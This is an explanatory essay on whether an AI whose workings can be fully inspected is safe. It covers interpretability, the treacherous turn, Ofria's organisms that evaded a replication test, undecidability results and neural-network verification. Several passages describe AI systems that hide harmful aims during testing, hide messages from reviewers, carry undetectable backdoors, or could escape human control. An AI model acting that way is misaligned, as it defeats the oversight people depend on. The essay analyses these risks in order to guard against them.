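# Whether an AI whose workings can be fully inspected is safe, and how far inspection predicts its future behaviour

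## What it means to inspect an AI and to call it safe

Reviewers can check an artificial intelligence (AI) system with black-box methods, using only its inputs and outputs, or with white-box methods, using the rules or numbers that turn inputs into outputs. A system is inspectable if reviewers can see every one of those rules or numbers, whether or not they understand them.

One view in AI safety is that people can trust an AI system simple enough to review in full, because they can foresee its motives. A motive here means whatever in a system makes it pursue some outcomes over others across many situations. The word doesn't imply feelings. Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, had a motive in this sense because it searched for moves that led to winning positions.

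The plainest wording of the claim comes from a reader's comment under *Groundwork for AGI Safety Engineering*, an introductory post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The reader proposed educating an early, less-than-human general AI in something like a preschool, with regular psychological evaluations, until its moral responses matched those of human children. At that stage, the reader wrote, the AI would still be "simple and transparent enough to audit", so people could make sure it was not deceiving them. The comment offers no argument for this. Researchers who have written about inspection at more length have usually claimed less.

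### Where the claim comes from

An older, related belief is that a machine cannot surprise the people who built it. The American computer scientist Arthur Samuel wrote that a machine has no will and that, except for rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He thought any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or derive from them.

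The mathematician Norbert Wiener rejected that belief outright in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He pointed to checkers programs that stopped from time to time, reviewed past games, and worked out which weighting of factors such as piece values and mobility best matched the winning games. They then played on with the new weighting, and after 10 to 20 hours they could beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener allowed that people may eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they can build. But he worried that this understanding could come too late, because a machine can finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so.

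Other writers treated readability as a design goal. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) cites several, including Margaret Boden, who in 1977 wanted programs to be "intelligible and explicit" so that humans would stay in control. According to the post, a common view is that black-box testing gives some confidence in a system, and that being able to inspect the system allows further methods of checking. This view does not imply that reviewers will foresee everything.

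Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) made a bolder claim, specifically about motives, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They conceded that nobody can guarantee the results of an agent's interactions with the world. For example, nobody could tell by inspecting Deep Blue that it would beat Kasparov, but an inspection might reveal that it searches for winning positions. Since computer chips run code almost perfectly deterministically, they hoped for strong guarantees about what an agent is trying to do, even as it rewrites itself. They were describing a research programme for AI designed with such guarantees in mind, and did not claim that any readable system is safe.

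An argument about testing gave inspection its present importance. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the proposal to keep a powerful AI in a closed environment, a "sandbox", and release it only if it behaved well. He replied, in a passage quoted in *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021), that good behaviour in the sandbox is "a convergent instrumental goal for friendly and unfriendly AIs alike", meaning that it helps with almost any final aim. A system with harmful aims and enough intelligence would behave well until people could no longer stop it. He called this later change in behaviour the "treacherous turn".

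An example with invented numbers shows how much this limits testing. Suppose reviewers start out 90 per cent confident that a system is safe, with a 5 per cent chance that it is unsafe and would eventually fail a test, and a 5 per cent chance that it is unsafe but would pass every test. A long run of clean results rules out the second possibility and raises the probability of safety to 90/95, or about 94.7 per cent. More clean results cannot raise it further, because both remaining possibilities predict them, so reviewers would need another kind of evidence to tell the two apart.

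Muehlhauser found that something similar had happened about twenty years earlier in very simple software. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying evolution in simulated organisms and wanted to stop mutations from speeding up their replication. He set the system to pause at each mutation, measure the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and delete any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. Rates held steady for a while and then rose. Ofria discovered that he had been giving the test environment the same inputs every time, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when those inputs appeared. After he randomised the inputs, organisms evolved that performed the rate-boosting tasks only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. He solved the problem by tracking replication rates along whole lineages and removing, as the simulation ran,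 any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

No one would say these organisms had a plan. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) likewise requires only that an AI system behave as if it were reasoning about the test. It compares such a system to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which people had programmed to detect an emissions test and switch to a cleaner mode. Ofria's case is also a reason not to rely too much on openness. The organisms were software in a simulation he had configured himself, but it was a rise in their measured replication that alerted him.

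*AI Safety Book*, an online textbook, makes the usual inference that because behavioural evaluation alone cannot catch a capable deceiver, people would need tools that look inside the AI. If Bostrom is right, people do need such tools, but that is no evidence that the tools work. *Groundwork for AGI Safety Engineering* extends the worry about deception to inspection, giving the example of a program that selects actions because they make it look safer to human inspectors than it is.

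### Four meanings of "inspectable"

In the weakest sense, an AI can be inspected if its code or weights are open, so that anyone with the file can read, copy and run it. This is only about access, and it applies equally to ten lines of code and to a network with billions of weights.

In a stronger sense, a model can be inspected if a person can follow one of its computations from start to finish. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton called this simulatability in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). A person takes the input and the model's numbers and, in reasonable time, works through every calculation that leads to the output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses the term with nearly the same definition, and its experiments limit the depth of decision trees, which sort cases by a series of questions, so that a person can follow them.

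How easily a person can understand a model depends more on its size than its type. Lipton argued that rule lists, linear models and decision trees are not inherently readable, since a long enough rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also noted that a decision tree's size can be measured by the number of questions in the whole tree or by the number that any one case passes through. A tree with 20 yes-or-no questions on each path can have 1,048,576 end points (2 to the power of 20). A clerk could work out the tree's result for one patient in a minute without knowing its results for most other patients.

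"Inspectable" can also mean that a person can say what each part does. Lipton calls this decomposability, and his example is a node in a decision tree that stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, treats every simulatable model as decomposable. That follows only if simulating a model includes understanding it. Someone could do a small network's arithmetic with a pencil without knowing what any of its numbers stood for. Labels on parts can also mislead. Lipton points out that in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a number and adds up the results, the number for flu vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

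The trust claim needs the strongest meaning, that a person can say what the whole system will do, including in cases nobody has tried. None of Lipton's categories guarantees this. His remaining one, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it provably settles on a single solution. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, list transparency to inspection and predictability as separate virtues, and Deep Blue shows how they differ. Its programmers had every line of the code but could not foresee its reply to a particular attack, because it calculated the consequences of moves better than they could. They could still foresee that it would steer play towards positions that count as wins.

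A forecast about a whole AI system can be about its particular acts or its aims. Advocates of inspection mostly hope to forecast aims. For programs in general, there are mathematical limits on both kinds of forecast, even when the full code is open to inspection.

### Written programs and trained networks

Much of the intuition that a fully inspectable AI is safe comes from programs that people write by hand. Walmsley's *AI and the Value of Transparency* describes older AI systems, whose rules were written by humans, as transparent by design because a reader can inspect the code and derive the output. The programmers had thought of each rule before adding it, which also limited these systems to what their programmers could think up.

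A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The weights determine what the network computes. People write the training program, which adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs fit the examples, but nobody chooses the individual values. After training, the weights stay the same for every input, while the activations, which are the numbers the network produces inside itself as it processes an input, change from one input to the next.

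A reviewer who opens a neural network finds numbers with no comments to explain them. A 2013 MIRI post quotes an engineer, Rodvold, who wrote in 1999 that inspecting such networks generally "yields little explicit information" about why they produced a result. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs. Its most ambitious part, mechanistic interpretability, tries to use a network's weights and activations to recover the algorithm it has learned. Researchers look for features, which are patterns in the activations that represent something, such as a concept. They also use ablation, which means disabling one part of the network to see how its behaviour changes.

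The contrast between written and trained systems is easy to exaggerate. MIRI asked whether a logic-based system would keep its advantage at 100,000 rules, and *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) similarly cautions that people cannot understand a very large number of simple rules. Kroll (2018) is more optimistic, arguing in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that algorithms are fundamentally understandable and that it is a mistake to call software inscrutable. Wiener had granted nearly as much in 1960, but he did not concede that the understanding would come in time.

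### Four meanings of "safe"

A rule can be easy to read and still do damage. Wiener imagined a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Anyone can understand the program's instruction, but it leaves out how many bottles people want to buy, and a reviewer who did not think to ask about that would find no fault in it.

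In its weakest sense, "safe" means that the system did no harm on the inputs people tried. Black-box testing can show this without examining the system's inner workings, so inspection has to prove useful for the meanings of "safe" that are harder to establish.

Calling an AI safe can mean that it will do no harm on any input it meets. Developers commonly set aside a random portion of their data for testing, so the test inputs are in-distribution (similar to the training inputs) rather than out-of-distribution (unlike them). Lipton cites image classifiers that did well on ordinary test images but failed on images with alterations too slight for a person to notice. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of a toaster designed for bread, in which cloth may catch fire. Mathematical proof of correct behaviour can cover far more cases than testing does. But the engineer John Fox warned in 1993,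 in a passage that MIRI quotes, that such a proof is only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions of use.

"Safe" can also mean that the system will remain harmless after it changes. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, and some systems keep learning while in use. Wiener's checkers programs are an early example of such learning. A reviewer who read a program's weighting would have known its policy at that time, but a few hours of play could replace that policy. Yudkowsky and colleagues set a much stricter standard. They imagined an AI that makes a million successive changes to its own code, and required that none of them be catastrophic.

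The broadest meaning of safety includes the system's effects on the world and how people respond to it. Lipton describes a model that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. This was correct in the data, because doctors had treated patients with asthma more aggressively and they had died less often. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would lose the treatment that had kept their risk low, and the rule would no longer be true. The rule is easy to read, but recognizing the danger requires knowing how hospitals treat asthma, which the model does not contain.

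Credit scores can become worse at predicting who will repay even if the formula that reviewers inspected stays the same. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its models with logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and gave interpretability as one reason. Borrowers can raise their scores by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which doesn't make them any more able to repay.

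## The argument that a simple system can be reviewed, and what it assumes

An argument that people can trust an AI because they can review it in full needs at least seven premises:

1. The reviewer sees everything in the system.
2. The reviewer understands it.
3. The system's motive is somewhere inside it, and does not arise jointly from the system and its surroundings.
4. The reviewer knows what those surroundings will be.
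5. The system will not change after the review.
6. The reviewer would recognise a bad motive.
7. The system that the reviewer reads is the one that runs.

If all seven assumptions hold, the reviewer can work out what the system will pursue and stop its release if necessary. If any of them fails, the system could still be safe, but the reviewer would not know that from reading it.

### A robot with a short rule list

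A warehouse robot that carries parcels might have 20 sensors, each of which gives only a yes or a no. One detects contact with the bumper, another a low battery, another a parcel on the tray, and several show the direction of a radio beacon. Many times a second, the robot goes down a short list of rules and follows the first one that applies. If something is touching the bumper, it stops. Otherwise, if the battery is low, it follows a painted line to the charger. Otherwise, if it has a parcel and the path is clear, it drives towards the beacon. If no rule applies, it waits.

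Twenty yes-or-no sensors have 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 364 eight-hour days to check them all, but a computer could do it in seconds. A reviewer can answer some questions without checking each case. Since the bumper rule comes first, the robot never drives on while something is touching the bumper, which settles 524,288 combinations at once.

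This reviewer sees everything because the supplier handed over the list, not because the list is short. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) uses "black box" both for models too complicated for anyone to comprehend and for models that a company keeps secret. Her example of a secret model is COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. She writes that, judging by its documentation, people could interpret COMPAS if its owner published it.

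The reviewer also understands the list. Rudin notes that people can handle only seven items at once, give or take two, and favours models with few terms because a reader can see how the variables work together. When a model is too big for this, people often build a simpler model that imitates it and read that instead. Rudin objects that an imitation that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and that even when the two agree, the imitation may have reached the answer in a different way. Journalists at ProPublica built an imitation of COMPAS that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS uses no information about race beyond what age and criminal history reveal.

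The robot could also remember its last ten readings, including the current one, and have a rule to turn round if something has blocked the path in at least eight of them. The rules would be as easy to read as before. But what the robot does next could depend on 200 yes-or-no values, which have 2^200 combinations, or about 1.6 × 10^60. A computer that checked a billion billion of these every second would need about 5 × 10^34 years to check them all.

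A reviewer can still be certain of some things without checking every case. Rudin describes an algorithm, CORELS, that searches for the best short rule list for a set of data. Checking every possible list might take a laptop until the end of the universe, even for a fairly small dataset. CORELS uses theorems to discard huge groups of lists at once, and it found the best list for a set of Florida criminal records in under a minute. Similarly, the robot's reviewer can work out that if the bumper rule is still at the top, the robot will stop in all 2^199 histories that end with something touching the bumper. But the reviewer has to think of the question first, and some very simple programs behave in ways nobody can predict, even with a definite question in mind.

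### What the rules leave out

The warehouse manager would say that the robot's purpose is to take parcels to the loading bay, but none of its rules mentions a loading bay. The robot drives towards a beacon, which the staff have put at the bay. If someone leaves the beacon on a forklift, the robot will follow the forklift around the warehouse. A defender of inspection could fairly answer that the robot's real motive is to reach the beacon, and that the rules include this. But a reviewer who knows this motive exactly may still not know where the parcels will end up, because that depends on where the beacon is.

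Even a check of all 1,048,576 combinations covers only what the sensors report. A cardboard box and a crouching worker might produce the same 20 answers, and a dirty lens might show a clear path where there is a wall. Input errors also affect models that don't use sensors. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, which people type in. If they get 1 per cent of entries wrong, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

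Rudin also cites a neural network for reading chest x-rays that used the word "portable" in the images, which described the equipment and not the patient. Such a model can become much less accurate in a hospital with different machines. She argues that an interpretable model would have exposed the problem. This supports inspection, but the reviewer would still have to find out what machines the next hospital uses.

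In a 2025 essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that an AI needs to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every one that someone could invent. This makes the premise about surroundings easier to satisfy. Most of the robot's 2^200 histories will never happen, since a battery does not switch between full and empty from one reading to the next. The reviewer has far fewer histories to check if they can tell which ones will happen.

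After the review, the robot doesn't change until a technician edits the list. Systems that keep learning can change without a technician, and experiments on trained models have found that motives can shift after an inspection. Carlsmith expects new abilities to alter an AI's psychology more deeply, and less predictably, than new opportunities do. He compares giving a very kind person the chance to kill you and take your money with giving them the same chance after a drug has raised their intelligence. He advises increasing an AI's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, and testing it thoroughly again before it gets any.

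A fault can be hard to recognise even in rules that fit on a single page. Suppose the supplier had put the battery rule above the bumper rule. Each rule is sensible alone, but a robot with a low battery would keep driving towards the charger while pushing against someone's leg. This happens in 262,144 of the 1,048,576 combinations. A computer checking them all would report the fault only if the reviewer had told it to look for movement during contact.

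*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes a further worry about more capable systems, the "nearest unblocked strategy". An AI that cares about certain prohibitions but also has a long-term aim may choose the closest plan that the prohibitions allow. A reviewer could read and approve every prohibition without thinking of that plan. Carlsmith adds that superhuman systems may use concepts that people are not in a position to understand.

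Finally, the robot runs what is on its chip, which may differ from the printed list. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed that checking source code cannot guarantee what the running program will do. The compiler, which translates source code for the machine, can insert a hidden password into another program even when neither program's source contains any trace of it.

Reviewers can check the chip in the robot without memory by feeding it all 1,048,576 input combinations and comparing its responses with the list. This works only if the chip has no memory, because a chip with a hidden counter could match the list throughout the test and depart from it a week later. So even a test that covers every input relies on knowing something about how the chip works inside.

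### The dilemma of simplicity and usefulness

The robot does well in this review largely because it is so simple, and nobody worries about its aims. An AI that could run the warehouse, negotiate with suppliers and write its own software would have aims worth worrying about, but no one could describe its workings on a page. A critic can therefore argue that any system simple enough to review in full is too simple to be useful, or at least too simple to have motives that anyone needs to predict.

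Developers could write powerful AI by hand instead of training it. Carlsmith sees the appeal, since people who code a system themselves start with the understanding that researchers now try to recover from trained networks. But he thinks no alternative is remotely close to rivalling machine learning. He suggests that developers might switch to a more readable approach before they build superintelligent systems, and that AI researchers might find that approach for them. He calls this by far the most speculative route to transparency.

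### Rudin's case for simple models

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, especially for structured data, meaning tables whose columns stand for something definite such as age or income. Her best-known example is a list of rules that CORELS produced from the Florida records. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, these three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS.

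In 2018 FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box to predict which borrowers would default, and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well as black boxes on the contest's data. She and her colleagues entered an interpretable model and won a prize. In earlier work on failures in New York's electrical grid, she found that the choice of algorithm changed performance by 1 per cent at most. Being able to read the results helped much more, because the team could find and correct errors in the data.

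To explain why good simple models exist, she notes that any dataset is finite, so many different models may fit it about equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. She offers this as a likely theory, not a proof. Models in the set can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular cases, so a good score on the available data is not enough to predict how a model will treat the next person.

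Later comparisons support her in part. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a systematic review, compared neural networks with models that calculate a separate contribution for each input and add them up. Neural networks used to do better on larger datasets with more columns, but the gap narrowed, and for recent years the review found no statistically significant effects on the difference in performance. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) also describes additive models as competitive on tables, particularly small ones.

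Simple models do worse in benchmarks that rank many methods together. *TabArena* (2025) gave the best version of the Explainable Boosting Machine, an elaborate additive model, an Elo rating of 1292, against 1569 for the leading neural network. A gap of 277 points means that the higher-rated method should win about five in six head-to-head comparisons.

*TabAbax* (2026) compares 41 methods on 98 classification datasets. An ordinary linear model with default settings came last with an Elo rating of 853, while the leader, a large pretrained network, had 1,405. But the linear model won about 20 per cent of its head-to-head comparisons, and a tuned, averaged set of linear models finished slightly ahead of a tuned random forest, which combines many decision trees. Elo counts wins and ignores their size, so a method that always loses narrowly will still rank near the bottom. The rankings are therefore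 consistent with Rudin's claim that the differences are often small, but not with a claim that readable models are usually the best.

Readable models also take more work. Rudin acknowledges that they require expertise in the subject and that finding the best one can be computationally hard. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that, across 216 datasets, methods designed to produce sparse models took significantly longer to train, which it calls an "interpretability tax". Rudin thinks the effort is worthwhile when a flawed decision could ruin someone's life. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) puts the burden of proof on whoever deploys the black box, and predicts that such a rule would keep nearly all black boxes out of these decisions.

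There is less evidence for data that isn't in tables. For images, Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with stored examples, such as a typical sparrow's head or throat. They were about as accurate as the ordinary networks her colleagues derived them from. But they are still neural networks, and a person could not work through one by hand the way they could work through the three rules about arrests.

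Rudin shows that a simple system can be useful, which is a good reply to half of the dilemma. The other half concerns motives. A list of rules that predicts arrests doesn't choose between plans or pursue an outcome across many situations. Judges can learn valuable things by reading a transparent model, for instance that it ignores the seriousness of the current crime, as COMPAS does. But this doesn't show whether people could read the aims of a system that acts for itself.

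### Drexler's case for narrow services

Perhaps people can get the benefits of advanced AI without building a general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that a single artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent offers "no compelling value" over a large collection of services that each perform a particular task. When people need a new service, existing services help develop it. The collection could then do anything a general agent could, without anyone having to give one system broad goals of its own. He gives translation as an example of a service that could become superhuman and remain safe, since its task is still to translate even if that requires knowing a great deal about the world.

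Drexler accepts that deep learning is opaque and may stay that way, and seeks to control each service by limiting the information and resources it receives. Reviewers then need to understand less about a system's insides, but the approach assumes they know its surroundings well enough to be sure that the limits hold.

He acknowledges that services "mitigate but do not solve" the problem of controlling AGI, that they could help people build dangerous agents, and that the conditions for preventing agent-like behaviour from emerging among them need further study. Reviewers might understand the task of every service and still miss what the services do together, which is the problem of the robot and its beacon on a larger scale.

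Carlsmith compares a later version of the idea, which Drexler published in 2023, to a corporation. Outsiders cannot read the employees' brains, but they can follow the company's plans if its memos faithfully record the reasons for its decisions. He is not sure this would work for AI. The parts might hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text, or a sufficiently capable system might not be able to think mainly in terms that people understand. It might also be more efficient to let the parts share a memory that nobody can read. Carlsmith expects readable systems to perform somewhat worse, though he thinks this may be worth accepting, at least sometimes. Even a little expensive work from an AI that people trusted could help them make other systems safe.

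### Why imperfect inspection is still attractive

For an AI with broad aims and the ability to act on them, Carlsmith thinks the central difficulty is testing. Such an AI will at some point have catastrophic options, such as escaping human control for good. Its developers need it to reject those options, but they cannot test this by offering it a real one, because if it accepts they do not get another try. They have to train and test it on safe inputs and hope that its good behaviour carries over to the dangerous options. He calls this "generalization without room for mistakes".

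People often predict how others would act in situations they have never faced. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance. Developers can also learn a lot about an AI from its behaviour. Suppose an AI can press a button that gives it extra computing power, and developers want to know whether it will leave the button alone when talking to fans of the Miami Dolphins, a football team missing from its training. They can train it not to press the button with fans of some teams, test it with fans of others, and become fairly confident about the Dolphins. This method may be less reliable for predicting whether an AI would seize power, because a real chance to do so may differ from every safe test in ways that one football team does not differ from another.

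Developers could try to fake the dangerous option, but a clever enough AI might notice and wait for a real one, and Carlsmith does not think people can count on fooling it. Behavioural tests are also unreliable for an AI that hides its aims, as Bostrom argued, so Carlsmith wants evidence from inside the system as well. He doubts that researchers are close to understanding a network well enough to be sure they have missed nothing important, but he thinks they can gain a good deal of safety without that level of understanding.

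In the earlier example with invented numbers, clean tests could not raise reviewers' confidence that a system was safe above about 94.7 per cent. Suppose they have an inspection method that catches half of the unsafe systems and raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of the safe ones. If the system passes, their confidence rises to about 97 per cent. If it fails, their confidence drops to about 78 per cent. Most such alarms would be false, but a 22 per cent chance of a concealed bad motive is enough reason to keep the system away from dangerous options.

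The gain depends on the method still catching unsafe systems. Carlsmith warns that if developers train an AI until it passes inspection, they may produce one that hides its motive better instead of one without it. He considers it much safer to keep the inspection out of training and use it only to check the result, although repeated checking and retraining can eventually have the same effect. If the method came to catch only 10 per cent of unsafe systems, while also flagging 10 per cent of safe ones, a pass would leave the reviewers' confidence that a system is safe unchanged at 94.7 per cent.

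## What mathematics says about predicting a program that can be read in full

A reviewer can read and understand every rule of a program and still have no way to answer a definite question about it except to run the program and wait. The Collatz rule, for example, fits in two lines. Starting from any whole number above 1, it halves the number if it is even, or multiplies it by three and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until the number reaches 1.

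Starting from 26, this takes 10 steps and the numbers never exceed 40. Starting from 28, it takes 18 steps and the numbers peak at 52. Starting from 27, the sequence begins 82, 41, 124, 62, 31, climbs unevenly to 9,232 at step 77, and reaches 1 only at step 111. The runs from 26 and 28 would have been a poor guide to this one. Mathematicians suspect that every starting number leads to 1, but nobody has proved it.

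Other questions about the same rule are easy to answer, so how far a reviewer can predict a program's behaviour depends on the question as well as the program. The rule halves a power of two until it reaches 1, so 1,024 takes exactly ten steps. It always turns an odd number into an even one, because three times an odd number is odd and adding one makes it even.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its result faster than by carrying out its steps. Nobody has proved that the Collatz rule is irreducible. But if an AI's choices were, reading its code would not let reviewers predict them any faster than running it. They would have to run a copy on the exact input the AI was going to receive, which they might not know, and the copy might not finish before the AI acted. Wiener worried about understanding that comes too late, and in this case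 more skill would not make it come sooner.

### A program with ten entries

A Turing machine is a very simple model of a computer. It has an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a few states. For each state and each symbol, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A machine with five states therefore has a table of ten entries, such as this one:

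| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, go to B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, go to D |
| E | halt | write 0, move left, go to A |

The machine starts in state A on a tape of zeros. It enters state E on its sixth step, but the cell there holds a 1, so it keeps running. It halts at step 47,176,870, when it first reads a 0 in state E.

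Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver problem in 1962. One version is to find the longest run that any machine with a given number of states can make before it halts. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock discovered the machine above in 1989, but nobody knew whether another five-state machine could run longer and still halt. In 1990 Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that this machine's run was the longest. An online group proved it in 2024 using Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the result.

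There are about 16.7 trillion possible five-state tables. After discarding duplicates and differences that never affect a run, the group still had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. They wrote "deciders", programs that report that a machine halts, that it never halts, or that the answer is unknown. The deciders could not settle thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen behaves erratically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it enters an endless loop. A computer that ran a billion billion steps a second would take about 1.7 × 10^26 years to reach the loop, so nobody could have found it by watching the machine run.

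A six-state machine has a table of only twelve entries, but about 1,214 such machines were still undecided when Blanchard and colleagues wrote. One of them, Antihydra, follows a rule much like Collatz's. Starting from 8, it turns each even number x into 3x/2 and each odd number x into (3x − 1)/2. It halts only if, at some point, the sequence has included more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers occur like heads and tails in coin tosses, the chance of this is about 4.84 × 10^−224,394,395. That strongly suggests Antihydra runs forever, but nobody can prove it. Blanchard and colleagues warn that such estimates can be wrong, because a bad probabilistic model can give a 100 per cent chance of halting to a machine that provably never halts.

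Larger tables can encode famous unsolved problems. People have built a 25-state machine that checks the even numbers above 2 in order and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number exists. The machine's 50 entries fit on a page, but a reviewer who could determine whether it ever halts would settle one of the oldest open questions in mathematics.

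### Why no method works for every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Suppose someone had a perfect checker, which took the text of any program and any input and always reported correctly whether the program would halt on that input. They could then write a program, D, that takes the text of a program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text. D loops forever if the checker reports that it would, and halts if the checker reports that it would not. When D is run on its own text, it therefore halts if the checker reports that D would loop forever, and loops forever if the checker reports that D would halt. The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

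In 1953, Henry Rice extended Turing's result on the halting problem to nearly every question about what programs do. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program will ever print the word "fire". To find out whether a program P halts on some input, a person could write a second program that runs P on that input, discards anything P prints, and then prints "fire". The second program prints "fire" exactly when P halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing showed that this is impossible.

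The same argument works for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. "Pursues harmful outcomes" would be such a property if someone could define it exactly. But anyone can check properties of a program's text, such as its length or whether it contains the word "fire".

### What follows for AI

Some researchers have drawn strong conclusions about AI from these theorems. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) consider a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted people. They assume that it contains a program that includes every program a universal Turing machine can run, which means every possible program, on input that may be as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would require people to simulate such a program, which the paper calls infeasible in both theory and practice.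 The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concludes more broadly that people cannot fully control advanced AI.

The theorems rule out any single method that gives the right answer for every program. People may still be able to prove something about a particular program, especially if its designers built it to make the proof easy. The warehouse robot's reviewer could prove that the robot stops whenever something touches its bumper, because the supplier had put that rule first. The busy beaver group also proved whether each five-state machine halts.

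Reviewers can also use a checker that sometimes gives no answer, as the deciders do, and refuse to run any program it cannot clear. They would reject some harmless programs and, with an AI as flexible as the one Alfonseca and colleagues imagine, might reject nearly everything useful. That would be a serious drawback, but they would still control what runs.

The theorems matter most for an AI that writes and runs its own programs. Reviewers who approve such a system in advance are approving programs that nobody has seen, and no general method can vet them all. Time limits help in one respect, because anyone can find out whether a program will print "fire" within its first million steps by running it for a million steps.

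A single pass through a neural network consists of a fixed number of multiplications, additions and simple functions, so it always ends and the halting problem doesn't arise. The problem can return when people connect a network to a memory and run it in a loop. A small network could store the ten-entry table above, and with an endless tape it would be a busy beaver. Real systems have limited memory and running time, so in principle people could try every case.

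In practice there are far too many possible inputs to check. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10^93 possible inputs just 20 tokens long. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that sees only inputs and outputs may, in the worst case, have to try them all. To do better, people have to use the model's internals or restrict the inputs to a set with a compact description.

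### Checking a finite network

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Each unit is either on and passes its number along, or off and outputs 0. Once people know which units are on, the rest of the calculation is linear arithmetic, which computers handle quickly.

A network with one input x and two units might compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Suppose reviewers want to prove that its output never exceeds 3 when x is between −2 and 2. The output is x if only the first unit is on and −x if only the second is on, and both values are at most 2. The output is 0 if both units are off, and they can't both be on, so the claim is true.

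Two units have four on/off patterns, but 300 units have up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), who introduced the verification program Reluplex, proved that checking a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. Anyone can confirm that an input breaks the property by running the network on it. But nobody knows a method that finds such inputs quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

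A neural network can encode a logic puzzle made up of requirements such as "a or b or not c", where each letter is 1 for true or 0 for false. A unit that computes ReLU(c − a − b) gives 1 if this requirement fails, which happens only when c is 1 and both a and b are 0, and gives 0 otherwise. With one such unit for each requirement, the network can output 1 minus the sum of the units, which reaches 1 only if every requirement holds. A few extra units can rule out inputs other than 0 and 1. So a fast way to check, for any network, whether its output can reach 1 would also be a fast way to solve every puzzle of this kind. Computer scientists have looked for a fast way to solve these puzzles for decades without success.

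A developer can also make a program hard to predict on purpose. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some networks can have behaviour that no efficient inspection of their weights will reveal.

### How large a network people can verify

NP-completeness is about the worst case, and many networks are much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex and used it to verify networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 on/off units, about ten times as many as earlier methods could handle. *DeepSafe* (2017) explains that Reluplex solves the linear part of the problem first and deals with the on/off choices only when it has to, so it can often ignore many of them.

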